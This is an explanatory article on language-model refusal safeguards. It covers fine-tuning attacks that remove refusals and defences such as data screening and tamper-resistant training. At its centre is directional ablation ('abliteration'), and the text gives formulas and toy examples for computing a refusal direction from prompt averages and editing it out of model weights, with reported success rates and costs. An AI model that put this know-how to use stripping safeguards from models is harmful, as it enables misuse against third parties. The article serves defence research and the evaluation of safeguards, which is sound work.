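# Safeguards that assume attackers need harmful data, and how they fare against data-free weight edits

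## How language models refuse, and what attackers change

Developers build safeguards into language models, or put them around the models, to keep people from using them for harm. The most familiar safeguard is refusal, as when a chat model declines to help with a fraud. Refusal can be removed, so developers have added further safeguards to protect it. Many of these make it hard to use *harmful examples*, which pair a harmful request with an answer that complies with it. Companies that let customers retrain their models screen the uploaded data for harmful examples. Some developers train a model so that later training on harmful examples fails or backfires. But a person who has a copy of the model can often remove its refusals without any harmful examples, so a safeguard that assumes attackers need them may protect very little.

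### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine this computation. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The program then lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. It computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. A model that has learned some chess is better at predicting the next move in a printed game, so pretraining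 on chess games leaves a good deal of chess knowledge in the weights. Pretraining on text about chemistry or fraud likewise leaves knowledge of those subjects.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse them. Developers teach it to do both by training it further on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Training on those judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Refusal training* is the part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It can be extensive. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B went through five rounds of training on about 100,000 safety examples.

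*Fine-tuning* is the general name for more gradient training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that makes a set of *m* desired answers as probable as possible:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

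Here θ stands for the current weights, $u_i$ for a user's request, $s_i$ for the standing instructions that come before it, and $a_i$ for the answer the trainer wants. The formula is the same for any kind of answer. The procedure teaches refusal if the answers are refusals, but if they are compliant answers to harmful requests, it becomes a *fine-tuning attack*, which is further training to weaken a model's safeguards.

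Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a cheaper way, low-rank fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size *d* × *k*, and learns only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank *r* is very small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while at *r* = 4 the matrices *B* and *A* together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They designed the method for ordinary customisation, but an attacker saves just as much storage and can share the small file just as easily.

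### Activations and the residual stream

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Unlike the weights, they differ from one request to the next. At a given layer and word position, the activation is a vector, an ordered list of numbers.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described them in a way that later work on refusal has taken over. Each word position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplified equation:

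$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_{\ell}(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(r_{\ell})_t + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(r_{\ell}(t))$$

The vector $r_{\ell}(t)$ is the stream at position *t* as it enters layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on one position at a time. The equation leaves out the rescaling of the vector before it enters each component. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, one can absorb most of that rescaling into neighbouring matrices, so the omission matters little.

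The stream carries information between layers but does no computing itself. If an early layer works out that a request concerns chess, that information can reach a later layer only through the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that it stays there until some layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so it can hold many signals at once. A signal may be a direction in this space, and the activation's component along that direction then measures how strongly the signal is present. Someone with access to the activations or the weights can suppress that one signal and leave most of the rest alone. *Directional ablation* uses this idea to remove a direction associated with refusal.

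### Unwilling or ignorant

A model may fail to help with a request because it declines or because it does not know the answer. The two are easy to confuse when judging only by the model's response. Some safeguards target refusal and others target knowledge.

A developer who wants a model that gives no help with chess could pretrain it on everything, including chess books and game records, and then train it to refuse every chess question. Alternatively, the developer could remove all chess from the pretraining text. The resulting model might still answer questions about the Sicilian Defence, but its answers would be nonsense. Neither model would help a chess player who can only chat with it. A player who can change the weights, however, only has to remove the first model's refusals, because that model has already learned chess. The second model would have to be taught the game, which takes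 game records, computing time and some skill at training.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe refusal-based and ignorance-based safeguards in *TamperBench*. Most documented attacks target refusal. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretrained models already contain broad knowledge relevant to many harmful tasks, so fine-tuning attacks often remove a refusal without teaching the model anything new.

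Real cases are less clear than the chess example. A model may know only part of a dangerous subject. Developers also try to erase knowledge after pretraining, and it can be hard to tell whether they have erased it or only made the model reluctant to produce it. The usual measurements don't cleanly separate willingness from knowledge either. Researchers commonly report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge (often another language model) finds that the attacked model complied. A compliant answer can still be wrong, so a high rate is good evidence that the model is willing to answer but much weaker evidence that it knows the subject.

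### Three kinds of access

What an attacker can do to either kind of safeguard depends on how much of the model the attacker can reach.

| Access | What the user can change | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The text of the request | The weights, and any filters on requests and answers |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | The training examples, and perhaps a few settings | The training method, screening of the data, tests of the result, and the weights themselves |
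| Full weights | The weights, the activations, the training method and the code that runs the model | Licence terms, but no technical control |

A person with chat access can try clever wording (a jailbreak), but this doesn't change the model. A hosted fine-tuning service lets customers change the model indirectly. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer can then use the result but never receives its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of such services on this division, in which users choose the data and the provider decides everything else. Controlling the data on a hosted service therefore means controlling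 nearly everything an attacker can use.

Attackers can do more than choose the training data when they have an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. According to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), they can also alter the model's architecture, its training objective and the process that generates its answers, among other things. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same. Hossain and colleagues conclude that measures a provider applies during fine-tuning, or as a repair afterwards, require a provider between the attacker and the model, so of the defences that act on the model itself, only those already in the weights at release come with the download. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) remind developers who are deciding whether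 to publish that they cannot take a release back.

### The attacks of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 three groups reported that fine-tuning could undo refusal training with very little effort. Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Before the attack, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst rating. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, 88.8% did. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

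Yang and colleagues ran a similar attack with 100 examples on eight open-weight models from five organisations. They tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, categories they had excluded from the training examples. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of such questions before the attack, and each answered at least 98% afterwards. The examples were all in English, yet the attacked Llama 2 13B model also complied with 98.5% of the questions in Chinese. *Utility*, meaning performance on ordinary tasks, hardly changed. The same model's average score on six general benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

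Large models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues applied low-rank fine-tuning to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on one graphics processor for under $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported success rates of up to 95% against GPT-4, using 340 examples and OpenAI's own service. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and minutes in 2024.

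These results fit the view that refusal training changes whether a model answers harmful requests without removing the knowledge it needs to answer them. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples takes five gradient steps, far too few to teach it 11 areas of wrongdoing, so the material for the answers must have been in the weights already. It is less certain how dangerous the answers were. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings look for inappropriate content and don't measure how much harm an answer could do.

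Newer models are still vulnerable. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general-ability test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under the attack that made it most harmful.

### How harmful data became the thing to control

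The early attacks all used harmful examples, so the examples seemed like the place to intervene. Yang and colleagues recommended that developers filter harmful text out of training data, use adversarial training to make the attack harder, and build "self-destructing" models that break when somebody trains them toward harm. Fine-tuning services tightened their screening. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported that by December 2023 the filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning was blocking explicitly harmful datasets.

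Experiments supported this focus. Huang and colleagues describe tests in which researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model to classify the sentiment of sentences, mixing in varying shares of harmful examples. The model became more harmful as that share grew, while its accuracy at the sentiment task stayed about the same. Training on the sentiment data alone barely affected its safety.

That last finding does not always hold. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of ordinary, harmless instructions, the share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The two results need not conflict, since sentiment labelling is a narrow task and Huang and colleagues favoured a gentle training setting partly because it does little damage by itself. Early results nonetheless suggested that harmful examples make the damage much worse but are not strictly necessary for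 it.

The formal definitions nonetheless put the harmful data at the centre. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, the attacker has a dataset $D_{\text{harmful}}$ of prompts *X* and harmful responses *Y*, and a budget that pays for a limited number of training steps. The attack is a search, within that budget, for

$$\underset{\theta[t]}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\, \mathcal{L}\left(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\, Y\right)$$

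where $M_{\theta[t]}$ is the model after *t* steps and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the harmful responses. A defence offers strong resistance if the model never crosses a set threshold of harmfulness, however long the training goes on. It offers weak resistance if crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker can afford. *Representation Noising* (2024), which proposes a defence of this type, adopts the same picture of an attacker with a harmful dataset. The definition was useful, because it gave defenders something to measure. It was also openly partial: the *Immunization* paper lists model editing, meaning direct changes to the weights, among the attacks that its framework does not consider.

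Kuo and colleagues identify an underlying assumption that the attacker must train harmful behaviour into the model. That behaviour may already be there, behind a refusal, in which case the attacker doesn't need $D_{\text{harmful}}$. There is then nothing to minimise in the expression above, and no training steps for a defence to count. A person with the weights can compute a refusal direction from the model's activations and edit it out, using some prompts for comparison but no harmful answers as training data.

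## Weight edits computed from a model's activations

Directional ablation calculates a change to the weights directly from averages of the model's own activations, whereas fine-tuning finds one gradually by lowering a loss on sample answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defined the form that most later work uses. The paper applied it to activations while a model runs and, permanently, to the weights. The weight edit has since become known as *abliteration*.

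### Computing the refusal direction

The calculation starts from two lists of requests, a harmful list *H* and a harmless list *B*. The model reads each request, and the person running it records the activation **x**(*t*) at one layer and one word position, before the model has written any of its answer. Averaging over each list gives two mean vectors, and the *refusal direction* **r** is their difference, scaled to length 1:

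$$\mu = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} \mathbf{x}(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} \mathbf{x}(t), \qquad \mathbf{r} = \frac{\mu - \nu}{\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert}$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests, such as their subject, and leaves mostly what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack. Each layer and position gives a candidate direction. For each model, Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

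### Removing it

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along **r**:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

The product $\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is a single number, which measures how strongly the activation points along **r**. Multiplying it by **r** turns it back into a vector, and the subtraction takes that vector away. Someone who wants a permanent change can do the same to a weight matrix *W* that writes into the residual stream:

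$$W' = W - \mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}W$$

Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{r}^{\top}$ gives $\mathbf{r}^{\top}W' = \mathbf{r}^{\top}W - (\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}W$, which is zero because **r** has length 1. The edited matrix therefore cannot write anything along **r**, whatever its input. If the edit covers everything that writes into the stream, no layer can add the direction back, and the edited model behaves exactly as if **r** were ablated from its activations throughout.

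Suppose activations had only three numbers, with a mean of (4, 1, 0) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, 0), so **r** = (1, 0, 0). After the edit, a layer that would have output (2, 5, 1) outputs (0, 5, 1). A real direction has nonzero values in all the coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same. If the means differed by (3, 4, 0), then **r** would be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an output of (2, 1, 1) would become (0.8, −0.6, 1), which has no component along **r**.

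The edit has the same form as the correction *BA* in low-rank fine-tuning, with *B* equal to −**r** and *A* equal to $\mathbf{r}^{\top}W$, so the correction has rank one, the smallest possible. But it involves no training, and no step of the calculation uses a harmful answer, a loss or a gradient. Choosing among the candidate directions takes some trial runs, which also need only prompts.

### Evidence from 13 chat models

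Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed and chose the direction using 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then tested it on other instructions.

The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse less often, and a separate safety classifier found unsafe content in their answers. The researchers also added the unscaled difference, μ − ν, to the activations at one layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions. In the toy case, this moves a typical harmless activation from (1, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 0), the harmful average. The models began to refuse the harmless instructions too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information and that yoga could be dangerous.

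The two tests support each other. Damaging a model at random might also stop it from refusing, but would be unlikely to make it refuse a question about yoga in fluent English. Some evidence also suggests that the direction matters when nobody intervenes on the model. On the smallest model, Arditi and colleagues studied a nonsense string that defeats refusal when a user appends it to a request. The string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while a random string of the same length did not. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it comes from one string on one model.

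On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised the *attack success rate* of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2% and that of Qwen 72B from 8.5% to 78.0%. The results for Llama 2 depended heavily on whether Meta's default instructions came before the user's request. The edited 7B model complied with 22.6% of the requests with those instructions and 79.9% without them, and the edited 70B model with 4.4% and 62.9%. Whoever runs the model can leave the instructions out, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for an open-weight release.

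The edit barely changed the models' utility. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU after the edit, down from 79.9, and 90.8 on grade-school mathematics, down from 91.2. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods (from 61.8 to 59.5 for the same model). Some change there is unsurprising, because the questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models tend to refuse. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost under $5 in computing, compared with up to $200 for the fine-tuning by Lermen and colleagues.

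Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not carry over to larger models. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, have since applied the edit to a 320-billion-parameter model. Refusal fell by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks, although many refusals about violence, sexual content and hate survived. Size alone is evidently not much of a defence. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found no uniform increase in resistance from older models to their successors, so a recent release date is not a reliable defence either.

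### What "data-free" means

Here, *data-free* describes an attack that needs no gradient training and no examples of harmful answers. The term is slightly misleading because the edit does use data. It requires the model's weights, a computer able to run the model, and usually a few hundred contrasting prompts, about half of them harmful, but no answers that comply with any of those prompts.

The difference matters because the answer is the part of a harmful example that is hard to get. Anyone can write a request for help with fraud, but writing a competent reply takes some knowledge of fraud or a model that is already willing to give one. A fine-tuning attacker's dataset contains prompts *X* and harmful responses *Y*. Directional ablation uses only the *X*, plus some harmless requests for comparison. Making the *Y* scarce, or making training on the *Y* fail, therefore does not affect anything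 the calculation uses.

Papers use several terms for this property. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, come closest to the usage here. To measure how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages, they needed versions of four chat models without that training. They chose edited models over fine-tuned ones because new training data would itself have affected the comparison. They call this the edit's "data-free property", meaning that it involves no gradient updates and no new training data. In the same passage, they explain that the direction comes from pairs of harmful and benign prompts.

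Kuo and colleagues prefer "gradient-free", though they too use 128 harmful and 128 benign prompts. Young uses the looser term "fine-tuning-free", which covers a method that fits its weight changes by optimisation but involves no fine-tuning in the usual sense. "Training-free" is also common, and it isn't limited to attacks. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of prompt pairs to compute edits that make models less obedient to harmful instructions. When prompts demanded sexism, the edit reduced the average rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%.

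These terms don't specify what an attacker needs, so a reader has to check whether each method uses gradients or compliant answers, how many prompts it takes, and whether it requires the weights. Directional ablation in its original form requires both the weights and the prompts, so chat users and customers of fine-tuning services can't use it.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues claim in their paper's title that a *single* direction mediates refusal. They are more cautious in the text, describing the work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction. Later researchers have found other directions.

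Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of means. Their search is not data-free, since it uses gradients and target answers, and they used it to study refusal as well as to defeat it. They required a refusal direction to pass two tests. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests while leaving harmless ones alone. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions. Each region is a cone, the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with no negative weights:

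$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\, \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \,\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

The cones had up to five dimensions. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because a wider residual stream has more room for distinct directions.

A cone of refusal directions mostly does not give refusal backups. If removing any one direction in the cone is enough to disable refusal, the attacker can choose among more targets without doing more work. Backups would require directions that each support refusal on their own, so that refusal survives the loss of any one of them.

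Testing for that is harder than checking whether two directions are perpendicular. Take an activation (2, 3), with one direction along the first number and another along the second. Suppose the next layer adds the second number to the first, giving (5, 3). If an edit removes the second direction before that layer, the activation becomes (2, 0) and stays there. The strength along the first direction is now 2 instead of 5, even though the two directions are perpendicular and the edit removed only the second. In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, and vice versa.

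Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change how closely the activation aligns with the other at any layer. Several refusal directions met this condition. Ablating just one of them worked much better than ablating a random direction, but the success rate declined with each further direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating enough of them together worked better than ablating the single difference-of-means direction. This is better evidence that the mechanisms are partly separate, and so that there is a little real redundancy. However, they optimised all the directions toward the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

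Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied different kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Besides harmful requests, models may decline questions that are incomplete, call for something the model cannot do, or assume that it has a body. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and several kinds of harmful request. The directions differed clearly, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular), and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. As the amount added increased, the model refused more harmful and harmless requests, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to brief statements that the model did not understand.

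Their ablation results are harder to interpret. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, while the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests it had non-safety reasons to decline. On a pooled test set, however, most single-category directions reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals, and the main safety direction reversed no more than 14% on any of the three models. That low figure is hard to reconcile with the collapse in the first test. A single direction common to all 11 sets reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a large component, and an attacker who removes it doesn't have to deal with each kind separately.

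The number of refusal directions in a model's activations therefore doesn't determine how many an attacker has to remove. Shi and colleagues make this point, and the results so far support it, since a rank-one edit removes most refusals even in models where researchers have found several directions. The one-direction view suggests that a defender could focus on that direction and either try to hide it from the attacker's calculation, as Truong (2026) does in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, or train the model to refuse without it. But the cone results suggest that a model may keep refusing after losing one direction and still fail when an attacker removes a neighbouring one, so testing such a defence against only the original direction is weak evidence that it works.

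### Recognising harm and declining to help

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method cannot easily separate these possibilities. The harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, so the difference of means between the two lists reflects both harmfulness and refusal.

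Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting tokens after the instruction. Requests clustered by whether they were harmful at the end of the instruction, regardless of whether the model refused them, and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt.

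They then checked that the difference was causal. They appended a question to a harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answered "No", but pushing its activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction could make a model decline a request without making it classify the request as harmful.

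*HARC* (2026) reports that the angle between the two directions varies with depth, and that in Llama 3.1 8B they diverge most in the late layers. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal while the signal of harm is still present.

If the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, removing refusal need not stop a model from recognizing harm. Kuo and colleagues found that after directional ablation, the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model still clearly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts before it began to answer. During the answer, activations for the successfully attacked prompts drifted toward those for harmless prompts. This result comes from one small model, but it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning attacks reversed refusals and left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

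A provider can still use the surviving signal in a model that marks a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads this signal and flags unsafe requests. On prompts that use persuasion to get past a Qwen 2 model's refusals, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to flag unsafe requests. On a hosted service, such a detector could catch requests that a customer's fine-tuned model would otherwise answer. It gives no protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave the detector out.

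### Whether safety has a place of its own

Other defence researchers hope to find the part of a model that holds its safety training and protect it during later fine-tuning. Because attackers can use directional ablation to find and remove refusal, it might seem that defenders should also be able to find and protect it.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* and found little support for it. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training, and used the *k* directions that accounted for most of the change to define a candidate "safety subspace". If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U_k$, the projection onto the subspace is $P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$, which extends $\mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}$ from one direction to several.

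Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace. The subspace held about the same share of both kinds of update, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have held a distinctly larger share of the harmful ones. The parts inside it were unusually effective for both kinds, making models better at mathematics or more harmful depending on the training data. The subspace seems to contain directions to which the model is generally sensitive.

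The experiment closest to a real defence used mixed data, about a fifth of it harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the resulting update that lay in the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and accuracy at mathematics. Removing the supposed safety directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. They also found that activations on helpful and harmful prompts occupied overlapping regions.

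The last finding is in some tension with the clean separations that Zhao and colleagues report, probably in part because of the choice of layer, position and measure. The weight experiments are easier to reconcile with directional ablation. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal in many models, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a region of the weights that serves only safety. Removing one direction could disable refusal even if no such region exists.

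This favors the attacker, who only needs to turn off the model's safety behavior and can accept a small loss of utility. A defender who restricts fine-tuning to "safe" directions loses some useful learning along with the harmful. These restrictions also do nothing against someone who has downloaded the weights and computed **r**, because that person edits the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model.

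## Listing what each safeguard assumes an attacker needs

The first step in judging a safeguard is to list what it assumes an attacker needs and can access. Suppose a company says that customers can't remove its model's refusals because a filter deletes harmful examples from their uploads. This assumes that an attacker needs harmful examples and can reach the model only through the upload form. If either assumption is false, an attacker may be able to remove the refusals even if the filter catches every harmful example. Making the list requires no experiments, and it helps show which ones are worth running.

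### The resources

Fine-tuning attacks and directional ablation draw on seven resources between them, but neither needs all seven.

| Resource | What it consists of | Does directional ablation need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | Harmful requests paired with answers that comply | No |
| Harmful prompts alone | The requests without any answers | Usually |
| Text from the dangerous field | Papers, textbooks or other writing that contains knowledge the model lacks | No |
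| Gradient training | The ability to train the model further on chosen data | No |
| Access to weights | A copy of the parameters that the attacker can change | Yes |
| Access to activations | The ability to record the numbers a model computes as it runs | Yes |
| Computing power | Processors, and time to use them | Enough to run the model |

Harmful examples, which pair forbidden questions with compliant answers, are easy to confuse with text from the field, which can teach the subject without any such pairs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to biological threats out of a model's pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model on 305 million tokens of scientific text to try to restore the knowledge. An attacker needs such text only if the model really lacks the knowledge.

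Anyone who can run a copy of the weights can also record the activations, but it can still help to consider these capabilities separately. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) distinguishes five: reading weights, changing weights, recording activations, changing activations, and searching repeatedly for a better attack. None of the three attacks tested in the paper uses all five, so a defence that stops one attack may not stop the others.

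A safeguard that relies on attackers lacking computing power is weak. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also consider it unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data holds attackers back. It is therefore uncertain how well a safeguard that makes harmful data scarce works, even against attacks that need the data.

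### What each family of safeguards denies

Most safeguards belong to one of five families.

| Family | Resource it denies or makes costly | Access it presupposes | Does a data-free edit avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Harmful examples | A hosted fine-tuning service, with private weights | Only if the attacker obtains the weights |
| Tamper-resistant training | Useful gradient training on harmful examples | Full weights or a hosted service | Yes in principle, because the edit involves no training |
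| Defences against directional ablation | Activations that reveal a direction worth removing | Full weights of the defended model, often without an undefended copy | No, because the edit is their target |
| Knowledge removal | Knowledge in the weights, which the attacker must replace | Any, including full weights | No, if the knowledge is really absent |
| Controls outside the model | Use of the model without the provider's checks | Chat or a hosted service | Only if the attacker obtains the weights |

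Data screening tries to keep harmful examples away from the model. Tamper-resistant training instead assumes that the attacker has them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, for example, assumes that the attacker has enough data to do real harm, and relies on making the fine-tuning too long or too expensive. Directional ablation requires neither harmful examples nor fine-tuning.

A data-free weight edit avoids tamper-resistant training only "in principle" because any further training can change a model's activations. Training a model to resist only fine-tuning might therefore also make it harder to edit. Comparing the resources an attack needs with those a safeguard assumes shows whether the argument for the safeguard covers the attack, but finding out whether the attack works requires testing it.

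Access matters most for data screening and for controls outside the model. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable a filter that comes with an open-weight model, however accurate the filter is.

### Finding the assumption in a paper

Papers rarely list their assumptions about an attacker's resources in one place. The assumptions are spread across the threat model (what an attacker can do and wants), the training loss and the list of tested attacks, and are sometimes inconsistent.

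*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. Its threat model covers only attackers who fine-tune, with unrestricted access to the weights and limited computing, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. This excludes directional ablation, even though that attack would fit within the limits on access and computing, since it needs the weights and very little computing.

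The limit reappears in the quantity that TAR minimises:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\left(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}}\right)\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\left(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack drawn from the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The first loss is low if the attacked model is still safe, the second is low if the model is still good at ordinary tasks before any attack, and the two λs set the balance between them. Directional ablation also turns one set of weights into another, so the formula could include it as an attack, but $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ contains only short runs of fine-tuning. The assumption about what attackers do therefore comes from the choice of $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$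 rather than from the formula.

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the result against up to 26 attacks, a lot for this field. The attacks differ in learning rate, optimiser, dataset, batch size and number of steps, and some train all the weights while others use low-rank fine-tuning. All of them need gradient training, so 26 attacks test the safeguard's dependence on that requirement no better than one would. Casper and colleagues observe that research on tamper resistance in general has mainly tested fine-tuning, although deleting some of a model's weights, rounding the weights or merging them with another model's can also weaken its safety.

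In Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, the assumption is built into the loss itself. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make a model fall apart if someone fine-tunes it toward harm. It uses two gradients, $g_a$ for the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ for the loss on ordinary ones, and trains the model to lower their cosine similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

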